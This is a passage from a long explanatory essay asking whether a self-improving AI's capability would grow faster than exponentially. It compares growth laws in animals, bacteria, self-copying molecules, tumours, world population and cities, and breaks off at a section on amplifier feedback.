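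Chess has the same feature. Felten imagines a player who makes a mistake on 1 per cent of moves in games of 50 moves each. She plays about half her games perfectly, so she would score at least 25 per cent against an opponent who never errs, which puts her within about 200 Elo points of perfection. Elo ratings therefore have a maximum, which research by Ken Regan suggested was around 3600. Felten put the best programs of the time at 3400 to 3500. As a program approaches perfect play, its Elo rating levels off like an S-curve, but the average number of moves between its mistakes rises to infinity, like a singularity.

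Ord calls the infinite time between failures a coordinate singularity, borrowing a distinction from the physics of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations became infinite at the event horizon, the surface from which nothing escapes, and physicists took decades to establish that the choice of coordinates caused this. Another singularity, at the centre, remained in every coordinate system.

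### What survives a change of scale

Ord points out that whether growth has a finite-time singularity doesn't depend on whether people use a measure or its logarithm. If A grows without limit as a certain date approaches, so does log A, because log A passes any finite level once A is large enough.

If dA/dt = A², with A = 1 at the start and time in years, then A reaches 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and 1,000 after 0.999 years. The natural logarithm of A is 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9 at those times. It grows much more slowly than A, but both become infinite at one year.

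Whether growth is exponential, by contrast, depends on the scale used to measure it. If dA/dt = kA, A grows exponentially, but its logarithm grows linearly, rising by k every year. Growth that is super-exponential without a singularity also depends on the scale. Under Ord's equation dA/dt = A log A, A grows super-exponentially, log A grows exponentially, and log log A grows linearly.

Raising the capability measure A to a positive power distorts growth less than taking its logarithm does, because it changes the growth exponent p but never moves it across 1. If researchers measured A² instead of A, an exponent of 1.5 would become 1.25, and one of 0.5 would become 0.75. So people who disagree only about which power of capability to use can still agree on whether growth is slower or faster than exponential, while those who disagree about whether to use a logarithm can't.

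Ord's result applies only to measures that grow without bound together, which he calls "similar". Reliability and the time between failures are not similar, because reliability stops at 100 per cent while the time between failures goes to infinity. No one expects a real system to reach infinity, so a fact about singularities can't replace a good measure of finite progress.

It makes sense to measure a self-improving system's capability by how fast it carries out AI research, because the feedback loop depends on that speed. An extra 400 points on any other scale counts for little if research goes no faster. This is more defensible than choosing whichever graph looks straighter, though someone must still decide what counts as twice as much research.

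### When a growth law carries over

People who cite bacteria, empires or atomic bombs in this dispute need a reason to think that AI will behave like them. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be saying that nothing is similar enough to the creation of machine minds for analogy to be useful, which leaves only causal modelling. *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes Hanson's reply that analogy and causal modelling are just two of many ways to reason with abstractions, meaning general concepts that apply to many different systems.

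Hanson added in a comment that everything is new at some point, and that people understand new things through abstractions learned from older ones. His own abstractions came mainly from research on economic growth, and in those terms he thought machine minds were relevantly similar to earlier turning points such as farming and industry. Yudkowsky preferred abstractions about optimisation, which concern how a process finds better designs and what happens when it redesigns itself.

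Hanson is right that nobody can build a causal model without concepts from somewhere, and his have the advantage that many researchers have tried them on many systems. But in all those systems, human brains did the inventing and stayed roughly the same, so the concepts' success is weak evidence about a case in which the inventor changes too. Yudkowsky's concepts address that change directly but have been tested far less. The two disagree about which causes matter, and general arguments about analogy won't resolve that.

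Research on how people reason gives a more useful standard. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) describe how people understand Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. A planet revolves around the sun because the sun attracts it and is more massive. People apply this whole causal system to the nucleus and the electron. They ignore the sun's higher temperature because it plays no part in explaining the orbit.

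A growth law carries over to a new case only if the mechanism that produces the law is present there. A similar curve or a feedback loop isn't enough. Yudkowsky makes the point about feedback loops against Chollet, who lists manufacturing robots and military empires as self-improving systems. If any positive feedback counts as self-improvement, a fission bomb also qualifies, even though it behaves very differently from an empire.

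The slowdown in science partly supports the sceptics, because only some of its causes should carry over to AI research done by AI. Chollet observes that as knowledge expands, researchers spend longer in training and work in narrower fields. Yudkowsky replies that this happens because every new human starts from scratch, whereas a machine could copy what another machine knows. Thorstad grants that artificial agents handle large stocks of knowledge well. This mechanism is therefore mostly absent when AI does the research, and the slowdown it causes shouldn't carry over. Thorstad's other mechanism, that researchers make the easy discoveries first, depends on the problems and should carry over in full. How strongly the slowdown supports the sceptics depends on how much of it each mechanism causes.

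The same test applies to anyone who expects AI to grow like a chain reaction. They must identify something in AI research that multiplies as neutrons do, and show that nothing uses it up first.

### How much a perfect record would prove

Suppose we knew of 100 growth processes, and all of them had stayed at or below exponential growth. Laplace's rule of succession says that after n cases without an exception, the probability that the next case is an exception is 1/(n + 2). With 100 cases, this is about 1 per cent.

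Yudkowsky uses the rule to make a different point in his reply to Chollet, but his explanation of it shows why it can't settle this question. The rule treats all the cases as flips of one coin with an unknown bias, and a self-improving AI may be a different coin. The dialogue *The Outside View’s Domain* gives the example of someone who has watched many people sleep. They can predict that another person will sleep for about eight hours, but should be less confident about a cat.

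Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 30 per cent chance of differing from the 100 cases in a way that affects growth, and that if it does, an exception is as likely as not. The overall probability of an exception is then 15.7 per cent. Extending the record from 100 cases to 1,000 lowers it only to 15.1 per cent, whereas evidence that cut the chance of a relevant difference from 30 to 5 per cent would lower it to 3.4 per cent. Beyond a modest number of cases, learning what held back the earlier processes is far more useful than collecting new ones.

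The rarity of super-exponential growth is still a reason to start with a low probability of it in AI, as Thorstad does. This evidence is strongest when earlier processes slowed for reasons that also apply to AI. One such reason is that matter and energy are finite, so AI's growth will almost certainly stop eventually. The level at which it will stop is harder to predict. For example, animal populations often stop growing when food runs short, but the size they reach can't be used to estimate how much algorithms could improve.

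## What do living things show about growth and its limits?

Most mammals and birds grow quickly when young, then slow down and stop, even if they have plenty to eat. Biologists have a detailed theory of why. Other living things grow under quite different rules, and comparing them helps separate what sets the growth exponent p from what ends growth. In this section, the quantity that grows is size, measured as mass, volume or number of copies.

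### Why an animal stops growing

An animal's metabolic rate is the amount of energy it uses per second. In 1932, the physiologist Max Kleiber found that the resting metabolic rates of mammals and birds rise as roughly the 3/4 power of body mass. By this rule, an animal with 16 times the mass of another uses only 8 times as much energy.

The physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed an explanation in *A General Model for the Origin of Allometric Scaling Laws in Biology* (1997), arguing that the network of blood vessels limits how much energy reaches the cells. West and Brown review the theory in *The origin of allometric scaling laws in biology* (2005). They assume that the network reaches every part of the body, that the capillaries, its smallest vessels, are the same size in every animal, and that natural selection has minimised the energy the heart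 spends on pumping.

Suppose a larger species has twice as many capillaries. In the theory, the total cross-section of the larger vessels stays the same from one branching to the next, so doubling the capillaries doubles the cross-section all the way back to the heart. The vessels must also be longer, by a factor of the cube root of 2, because the capillaries fill a larger body. Blood volume is cross-section times length, so it rises by a factor of 2^(4/3), or about 2.5. Since blood volume is proportional to body mass, the number of capillaries rises only as the 3/4 power of mass. The energy supply does too, because each capillary delivers the same flow.

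In *A general model for ontogenetic growth* (West, Brown and Enquist, 2001), the same three researchers applied this to a single animal as it grows up. The animal spends part of its energy on maintaining the cells it has and the rest on making new ones. Every cell costs about the same to maintain, so upkeep rises in proportion to the mass m. Whatever is left over pays for growth:

dm/dt = a m^(3/4) − b m

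Here a measures the energy supply and b measures upkeep, each divided by the energy needed to make new tissue. Growth stops when supply equals upkeep, or a m^(3/4) = b m. Dividing both sides by b m^(3/4) gives m^(1/4) = a/b, so the final mass is (a/b)^4. If a = 2 and b = 1, the final mass is 2^4 = 16.

| Mass | Supply, 2m^(3/4) | Upkeep, m | Left for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
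| 10 | 11.2 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The animal's growth curve is S-shaped, and it gains mass fastest when it is just under a third of its final mass. The energy needed to make a new cell doesn't affect the final mass, because it appears in both a and b as defined in *Modelling universality and scaling* (West, Enquist and Brown, 2002) and cancels out of the ratio a/b. If making a cell took less energy, the animal would reach a mass of 16 sooner but would still stop growing there.

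Growth has a ceiling because upkeep rises faster than supply as the animal gets bigger. Without upkeep, the animal would have p = 3/4 and would keep growing forever, as the fourth power of time. Diminishing returns in the supply therefore slow growth but don't stop it on their own.

### Disputes over the 3/4 power

Before Kleiber, biologists accepted a "surface law", which *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) traces back to 1839. A resting animal loses heat mainly through its surface, and surface area rises as the 2/3 power of volume, so metabolic rate should too. Dodds, Rothman and Weitz, in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, took 2/3 as the default and tested whether the data ruled it out. The best-fitting exponents were very close to 2/3, at 0.668 for 357 mammal species lighter than 10 kilograms and 0.664 for 398 bird species. When they added the larger mammals, the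 exponent rose to 0.71, and the data ruled out both 2/3 and 3/4. They doubt that any single exponent describes all mammals.

They also call the 1997 derivation mathematically incorrect. When they reworked the step that minimises the heart's effort, the equations implied vessel walls of negative thickness, and reasonable repairs gave an exponent of 6/7. Assuming the shape of the network from the start can still give 3/4, but then the theory no longer explains why natural selection would produce that shape.

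West and Brown say the 3/4 exponent is an approximation, exact only where blood travels in pulses through most of the network. Because narrow vessels damp the pulse, they expect a lower exponent in small mammals, and they cite the analysis by Dodds and colleagues as evidence. Their reply fits the mammal data fairly well, but it doesn't fix the derivation.

The disputed exponent affects the mass at which growth stops. If supply is proportional to mass raised to a power c below 1, the final mass is (a/b)^(1/(1 − c)), a general formula that appears in *Understanding patient-derived tumor organoid growth*. With a = 2 and b = 1 as before, the final mass is 8 if c = 2/3 and 128 if c = 6/7. Growth stops under every proposed exponent because all of them are below 1. If c were 1, supply and upkeep would both rise in proportion to mass, and an animal that started with any surplus would grow exponentially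 without limit.

Experiments on isolated cells are good evidence that cells in large animals could work faster than they do. In living mammals, each cell's energy use scales as the −1/4 power of body mass, so a cell in a species 10,000 times as heavy as another uses a tenth as much energy. West and Brown predicted that this difference would disappear if cells from different mammals grew in a dish with unlimited supplies, and the measurements they present agree. The experiments are weaker evidence for the blood-vessel theory, because cells in a dish also don't have to shed heat through an animal's skin.

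The growth equation's S-curve describes many animals well, but not all animals follow it. West and Brown show that growth data for 13 animals, from shrimps to cows, fall close to one curve after rescaling. However, Hirst and Forster (2013), in *When growth models are not universal*, compared three models on 58 species of marine invertebrates, and exponential growth fitted best in about 73 per cent of cases. According to *A new framework for growth curve fitting*, the percentage growth rate of salps and doliolids, jelly-like animals that drift in the sea, rises as they develop, so they could grow faster than exponentially for a time.

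### Bacteria in a flask and on a plate

Each bacterium takes in food through its own surface, so in a well-stirred flask with plenty of food, an extra cell doesn't slow the others. The population therefore grows at a rate proportional to its size, which means p = 1. *Nonequilibrium Entropic Bounds for Darwinian Replicators* states more generally that anything that copies itself from raw materials grows exponentially while those materials are plentiful.

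That condition soon fails. If a bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram divided every 20 minutes, and its descendants did the same, they would outweigh the Earth in about 44 hours. In a real flask, the food runs out within a day or so.

When the same bacteria form a large colony on a solid surface, the cells in the middle use up the food beneath them, and only those near the edge keep dividing. The edge then moves outward at a constant speed. Suppose a round colony's radius starts at 1 millimetre and grows by 1 millimetre a day. Its area is 3.1 square millimetres at the start, 12.6 after one day, 28.3 after two and 50.3 after three. The area grows at a rate proportional to the length of the edge, which is proportional to the square root of the area, so p = 1/2. In a solid ball of cells that divide only at the surface, p = 2/3.

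Growth slows relative to size because a shrinking share of the colony is growing, though the cells at the edge may still be dividing as fast as before. If only the outer tenth of a millimetre grows, that band is 19 per cent of the colony at a radius of 1 millimetre and 2 per cent at a radius of 10 millimetres.

Crowding can have a similar effect even without a food shortage. *Universal principles of cell population growth follow from local contact inhibition* (Kimmel, Marzban and colleagues, 2026) studies cancer cells, which may stop dividing when neighbours press against them. From different assumptions about this process, it derives exponential growth, growth at an advancing edge and several curves that level off. The growth exponent therefore depends on how many of the cells can get what they need to divide, and is not a fixed property of a species or cell type.

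### Molecules that copy themselves

Chemists have built much simpler systems that reproduce. *The Beginning of Systems Chemistry* (Strazewski, 2019) recounts the early work of the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski, who studied short synthetic DNA strands that copy themselves, and of the biologist Eörs Szathmáry, who developed much of the theory. A template molecule holds two building blocks side by side until they join, forming a new copy of the template. If the copy then comes loose, both molecules can act as templates, and growth is exponential.

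The copy often stays stuck to its template, because the forces that hold the building blocks in place also hold the finished copy. A template with a copy stuck to it can't make another. If T is the concentration of free templates, pairs form in proportion to T². When nearly all the templates are in pairs, the total concentration is also roughly proportional to T², so the concentration of free templates is roughly proportional to the square root of the total. Only free templates make copies, so p = 1/2. Chemists call this the square-root law, and *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* reports that it holds in many such systems.

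In an experiment reported in *Recognition-Encoded Molecules* (2024), chemists tested how the concentration of a template affects the initial rate at which new molecules form. They mixed equal amounts of two building blocks in chloroform and added the template at 0, 5, 10 or 20 millimoles per litre. The rates fell near a straight line when plotted against the square root of the template concentration. On that line, raising the concentration from 5 to 20 doubles the part of the rate due to the template, whereas exponential growth would quadruple it. Four concentrations are too few to distinguish an exponent of 0.5 from one of, say, 0.6, but they make the exponent of 1 needed for exponential growth unlikely.

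Theory also allows growth faster than exponential. In the 1970s, the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed the hypercycle, a ring of self-copying molecules in which each kind helps to copy the next. Each new molecule can therefore copy itself and speed up the copying of another kind. With two kinds at concentrations x and y, each grows at a rate proportional to x times y. If the two are equally common, the rate is proportional to x², so p = 2 and growth is hyperbolic.

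The exponent also affects competition between molecules. With p = 1/2, a molecule's percentage growth rate falls as it becomes common, which protects rare kinds. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* describes the result as "coexistence of everyone", with no Darwinian selection. With p = 2, the percentage growth rate rises with abundance, so an early lead is very hard to overturn, even for a much better design. A newcomer ten times as good at copying but a thousand times rarer would grow at only a hundredth of the established molecule's percentage rate.

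All these systems run out of building blocks. If new blocks arrive at a fixed rate, that rate limits how fast copies can form, whatever p was before. Even a hypercycle would then grow no faster than linearly.

### Tumours

Tumours are the best candidates for super-exponential growth in living tissue. Pérez-García, Calvo and colleagues (2020) reported it in *Universal scaling laws rule explosive growth in human cancers*. Tumour cells take up a lot of glucose, so doctors inject patients with a radioactive form of it and scan for where it collects. The researchers used scans taken at diagnosis to compare each tumour's total uptake with its volume. Across cancers of the lung, breast, bowel, brain, and head and neck, uptake rose as about the 5/4 power of volume. Doubling a tumour's volume therefore multiplies its energy use by about 2.4, compared with 1.7 for doubling an animal's mass under Kleiber's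 law. The researchers then checked the implied acceleration in growth against repeated measurements of tumour volume in large groups of patients.

Their growth equation has the same form as the one for animals, with 5/4 in place of 3/4:

dV/dt = a V^(5/4) − b V

The change reverses the effect of the balance point. With a = 2 and b = 1, supply equals upkeep at a volume of 1/16. Below that size the tumour shrinks, and above it the surplus increases as the tumour grows. For aggressive tumours the researchers ignore the upkeep term, and the modelled volume then becomes infinite in a finite time. With a = 1 per month, a tumour that starts at volume 1 would reach that point in four months.

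Pérez-García and colleagues attribute the acceleration to evolution inside the tumour. More cells produce more mutations, some mutations make cells divide faster, and those cells come to outnumber the rest. One of their models represents this by letting the division rate rise with the total number of cells.

A rough calculation shows how p can exceed 1 in such a model. The number of cells at the tumour's surface rises as the 2/3 power of its volume. The surface advances at a speed proportional to the square root of the division rate, a standard result for spreading populations. If the division rate is proportional to volume, the speed rises as the 1/2 power of volume. Multiplying surface area by speed gives p = 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6. Each route alone has diminishing returns, but their exponents add up to more than 1, as Cunningham and colleagues found can happen for feedback loops in general. In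 a flat tumour the sum would be 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and growth would be only exponential. This fits the researchers' conclusion that the super-linear pattern requires three dimensions.

The scans at diagnosis are weak evidence on their own because they measure each patient only once. If aggressive tumours tend to be larger by the time doctors find them, large tumours would show unusually high glucose uptake even if no tumour's growth accelerated. Repeated measurements avoid this problem, and a later study uses only these.

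In *Growth exponents reflect evolutionary processes and treatment response in brain metastases*, Ocaña-Tienda, Pérez-Beteta and colleagues (2023) searched the records of 1,133 tumours that had spread to the brain. They found 96 that had grown across three consecutive scans and met their other conditions. Ten of these were untreated, and their median growth exponent was 1.59. The median was about 0.64 among treated tumours that were growing again, and 1.44 in 20 mice with untreated human lung cancer cells in the brain.

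These figures are suggestive, but they come from only ten tumours. Three scans are also just enough to calculate the equation's three unknowns, so no data remain to test whether the equation fits. The mouse data are more persuasive because each mouse provided four usable measurements. The difference between treated and untreated tumours also fits the proposed mechanism, since treatment kills some kinds of cell and leaves less variety for selection to act on.

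The simulations in the same study suggest that the acceleration may be temporary. In one virtual tumour, the share of fast-growing cells rose from 10 to 94 per cent over several months, and the exponent for that period was 1.53. With only one kind of cell, the exponent was between 0.6 and 0.7. The higher value came from faster cells replacing slower ones. Once they have done so, growth can keep accelerating only if still faster cells appear. Most combinations of advantages that the researchers tried gave exponents below 1.

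An earlier paper, *Does tumor growth follow a "universal law"?* (Guiot et al., 2003), fitted the S-shaped animal curve to tumours in the laboratory, in rats and in people, and reported a very good fit. The percentage growth rate on that curve falls from the beginning, so this finding and the newer ones can't both be right about the same tumour at the same stage. The newer studies have better data on patients. They make it plausible that some untreated human tumours grow super-exponentially for months, but not that tumours do so throughout their lives.

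No tumour comes close to its singularity. The tumours in the mice had nearly filled the brain by day 25, and the researchers discarded later measurements because lack of space would have distorted them. A tumour also depends on its host's circulation, a link that Herman, Savage and West (2011) model in *A Quantitative Theory of Solid Tumor Growth, Metabolic Rate and Vascularization*. Parts of a tumour can die where blood doesn't reach them, and if the tumour kills its host, it loses its blood supply altogether.

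### Every regime, and an end to each

| What grows | p | What sets p | What ends growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal body | about 3/4, before upkeep | Supply network or body surface | Upkeep absorbs the whole supply |
| Bacteria in a flask | 1 | Every cell feeds itself | Food runs out |
| Colony on a plate | 1/2 | Only the edge grows | Food or space runs out |
| Molecules that stick to their copies | 1/2 | Most templates are blocked | Building blocks run out |
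| Hypercycle (theory) | 2 | Copiers speed up other copiers | Building blocks run out |
| Some untreated tumours | about 1.25 to 1.6 | Faster-dividing cells take over | Space or blood supply runs out |

Bacterial growth, like the growth of reinvested savings, refutes the claim that all known growth is sub-linear. The narrower claim that nothing grows super-exponentially is harder to refute, because the hypercycle is theoretical and there are few tumour measurements. Those measurements are still evidence against it, and tumours are the case in the table that most resembles self-improvement, because their cells get better at multiplying as they multiply.

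The sceptics have a stronger case when they argue that growth ends. Every process in the table stops when it runs short of food, space, blood or building blocks, and a higher exponent only brings the shortage on sooner. A litre of rich broth can support roughly a trillion bacteria, which is about 40 doublings from a single cell, or a little over 13 hours at 20 minutes each. A second litre would allow one more doubling, adding only 20 minutes of growth. Studying bacteria can't tell us whether software depends on a similarly limited resource.

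## Have human populations, cities and economies ever grown faster than exponentially?

Unlike bacteria in a flask, people can respond to a food shortage by inventing a better plough. If larger populations also invent more, humans might follow a different growth law from most living things. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, electrical engineering researchers at the University of Illinois, proposed such a law in *Science* in November 1960.

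### The 1960 formula

Crowded animals compete for food, so their populations grow more slowly as they get larger. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate and form coalitions, which could make a larger population better at surviving. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

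N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The growth exponent p is about 2, so doubling the population roughly doubles its percentage growth rate. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity. In 1960, 67 years were left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years and the one after that about 17.

The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, in mid-November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, too wide to single out a day. Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the choice of Friday 13 November was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

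That date has now passed, so the table compares the formula with what happened. The actual figures up to 1990 are those the economist Michael Kremer (1993) used in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. The 2026 population is a United Nations estimate that Pielke (2026) gives in *Doomsday Friday*. Kremer's growth rates are averages over the years after each date, except the 1990 rate, which covers the 1980s.

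| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula's yearly growth | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.19% | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2026 | 205 (on 1 January) | 8.3 | 114% | just under 1% |

For about thirty years the forecast did well. It consistently beat conventional projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s, according to an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall reported in Nautilus's *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Population fell behind the formula only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

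Those thirty years are better evidence than the original fit, because the researchers could not have adjusted the formula to match them. But the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, long before the population fell below the curve. The population stayed close to the curve for decades after that peak because it had started slightly above it.

The formula also fits a shorter stretch of history than von Foerster's team believed. Yakovenko refitted the data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 by plotting one divided by the population. On this graph, hyperbolic growth with p = 2 is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. The plotted data are close to a straight line from about 1800 to 2000, and that line, if extended, reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700 the population also grew super-exponentially, but much more slowly. If that earlier pattern had continued, the world would have about 0.8 billion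 people today. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

He also predicts that population will peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion. This prediction is much less convincing, because it comes from choosing a symmetrical curve that bends away from the singularity rather than from data on births. The UN's estimate for 2026 is already higher than his peak, though he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

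### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues had a curve but only a rough idea of what caused it. Kremer supplied a mechanism with two parts.

One part is the economist Thomas Malthus's idea that when people have more than they need to live on, the population grows until the surplus is gone. Technology therefore determines how many people the land can support. Suppose output is A × N^(2/3), where A is now the level of technology and land is fixed. Output per person is then A divided by the cube root of N. If technology doubles, the population must grow eightfold before output per person returns to its old level, because the cube root of N must also double.

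An idea also takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer assumes that the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to population.

Under these assumptions, with the numbers above, population's percentage growth rate is three times technology's. Technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to N, so population's is too, which gives dN/dt = cN² for some constant c. The growth exponent is 2, almost exactly what von Foerster's team found.

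Ideas may get harder to find as technology advances. Kremer considers a version in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. With the same output equation, p falls from 2 to 5/3. Growth is slower but still super-exponential, because each advance also increases the number of inventors.

He tested the model on 37 periods going back a million years. Yearly growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people, and near zero when the population was near zero, as the model requires. When he estimated the exponent p from the data, he got values from 1.9 to 2.4.

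Kremer shows that if technology's growth depended only on its existing level, and not on population, each doubling of technology would have to make its percentage growth rate eight times higher to reproduce the historical pattern. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not increase anywhere near eightfold.

### Regions that lost contact

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. The people on either side had similar technology at first, and the larger regions presumably had more people. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by about 1500, when Europeans re-established contact. Kremer compared the regions as they were at that time.

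| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 |

The regions' order of technological development matches their order of size. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and methods of making fire, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to population, the four regions that still had inhabitants would have only a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

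This comparison tests the mechanism, because a worldwide trend can't explain differences between regions that had no contact. But it includes only four cases. The regions also differed in climate, soil and which plants and animals people could domesticate, so the 1-in-24 figure overstates the role of chance.

The model predicts the regions' ranking by population density better than it predicts the densities themselves. When Kremer set it to match the density of the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate. The model also required population to affect growth about six times as strongly as it does in the worldwide data. He suggests that poor estimates of early population and differences in land quality could explain part of the gap. The comparison supports the claim that more people produce more technology, but it is weak evidence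 for any exact value of p.

### A smooth curve or a few jumps

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) extended the argument from people to economic output by fitting a super-exponential equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Unlike von Foerster's formula, the equation includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible paths instead of one. In the median path, output reaches infinity in 2047. Compared with what the equation predicts, growth was surprisingly fast during the Industrial Revolution and surprisingly slow in recent decades.

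The researcher Ben Garfinkel objects in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too unreliable to support such a fit. Economic historians have no measurements of world output for dates like 5000 BCE, so they multiply a rough guess at population by a guess at income per person, which assumes that most people lived near subsistence. For most of its length, Roodman's series therefore largely repeats the population series and adds little independent evidence to Kremer's.

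The population estimates have the same weakness. Many of the figures after 200 BCE are based on Roman and Chinese censuses, but earlier figures rest on archaeology and anthropology. Kremer replies that early growth rates must have been tiny even if the estimates are badly wrong. Population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by about 0.04 per cent from then until the year 1, and by about 0.07 per cent from then until 1600.

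His reply is convincing about the overall acceleration, because no plausible error could explain the difference between Stone Age and twentieth-century growth. But the averages don't show whether growth sped up gradually or in a few steps.

Robin Hanson argues that the world economy has accelerated in steps. In his account, it has grown exponentially (p = 1) in each of three successive modes, doubling roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth accelerated only during the two transitions between modes.

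A single smooth hyperbola for the whole of history looks unlikely, though the statistics don't settle the matter. Kremer finds no break in 1800 when he uses all the data and weights each period by its length, but he can find one if he ends the data in 1960. Yakovenko needs two separate curves, which meet in 1693, to fit the data. Birchenall points out that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend of the first farming societies would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

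If growth accelerated smoothly because of Kremer's loop, it should keep accelerating as long as the loop stays intact. If it instead accelerated because of two rare transitions, the past gives little guidance about when a third will come or how large it will be.

### How the loop lost a link

Population growth slowed because people became richer, not because the world ran out of food or space. Kremer explained the slowdown in 1993 with his fuller model, in which population takes time to respond to better technology. As inventions arrive faster, births can't keep up, so income per person begins to rise. Higher income at first means that more children survive, but at high incomes people tend to have fewer children, partly because parents with more education and higher wages give up more income when they spend time raising them. Once enough people have high incomes, further progress lowers population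 growth instead of raising it.

IBTimes UK reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

In the loop, people produced ideas, ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. The first two links still work, but in rich countries higher output no longer leads to more people.

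The elasticities of separate routes add, but the elasticities of the links within a route multiply. If one per cent more people lead to one per cent more ideas, and those lead to one per cent more output, but more output leads to no extra people, the elasticity around the loop is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. A loop can therefore stop accelerating because of one link, even if the others work as well as before.

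Scott Alexander (2019) concludes in *1960* that falling birth rates cancelled the singularity. He adds that AI might restore the missing link by letting people turn money into researchers.

Economies kept growing after the link broke, but their growth no longer accelerated in the same way. Kremer notes that growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 per cent a year during the nineteenth century. Another fourfold rise in the twentieth century would have taken it to 8 per cent, but it certainly did not pass 3.5 per cent.

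World population is the best-documented case of super-exponential growth over a long period. Its growth rate rose from almost nothing to 2 per cent a year over thousands of years, whether smoothly or in steps, so such growth can last a long time. But the growth rate peaked about sixty years before the predicted singularity, and the population has less than tripled since 1960. People who fitted the curve could not have predicted this from the curve alone. They would have had to ask whether each link in the feedback loop between population and technology would still hold at higher incomes.

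### Do cities accelerate?

Cities might have a similar loop on a smaller scale. In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues compared cities of different sizes within the same country. Many social and economic outputs, including wages, patents and serious crimes, rose as roughly the 1.15 power of population. A city with twice the population of another would produce about 2.2 times as much, or 11 per cent more per person. Infrastructure rose more slowly than population. Road surface, for example, rose as about the 0.83 power, so larger cities needed less of it per person.

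West, who also helped to develop the theory of animal growth, used nearly the same equation for cities:

dN/dt = a N^1.15 − b N

As a city grows, its supply rises faster than its upkeep, whereas an animal's supply rises more slowly. A city above a certain size would therefore grow super-exponentially towards a singularity, but West argues that it would run short of resources and collapse first.

A major innovation can change a and b, so that growth starts again on a new curve. But each new curve starts from a larger city. If upkeep is negligible and a returns to the same value each time, a city ten times as large reaches its next singularity in about 29 per cent less time. West concludes that innovations must come faster and faster to sustain such growth.

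The exponent of 1.15 is not certain enough to support this argument. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues tested it in *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws* (2015) by redrawing the boundaries of cities in England and Wales according to population density and commuting. Most of their measures rose in simple proportion to population, an exponent of about 1, wherever they drew the boundaries. The exponents of the other measures changed considerably with the boundaries. With an exponent of exactly 1, West's equation gives ordinary exponential growth and no singularity.

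The statistician Cosma Shalizi raises a different problem in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011). Large cities have a larger total output than small ones mainly because they have more people, so a graph of total output against population looks close to a straight line regardless of how output per person varies with city size. Shalizi examined output per person in American cities and found that size explained little of the variation, and that a logarithm fitted about as well as a power law.

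Even if the exponent were reliable, it would not show that cities grow faster than exponentially. Bettencourt and colleagues compared many cities at about the same time, which doesn't show how any one city grows. A city can also grow by attracting people from elsewhere, which doesn't increase the world's population. And West's equation assumes that a city turns its surplus output into more inhabitants, which stopped being true for the world as a whole when richer people began to have fewer children.

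## What do amplifiers and nuclear chain reactions show about feedback?

Kremer's loop between people and ideas stopped accelerating when one of its links failed. Engineers have a simple test for whether feedback in a machine will die away or grow. They use the loop gain, which is the size of a small change after one trip round the loop divided by its original size.

### Loop gain in an amplifier

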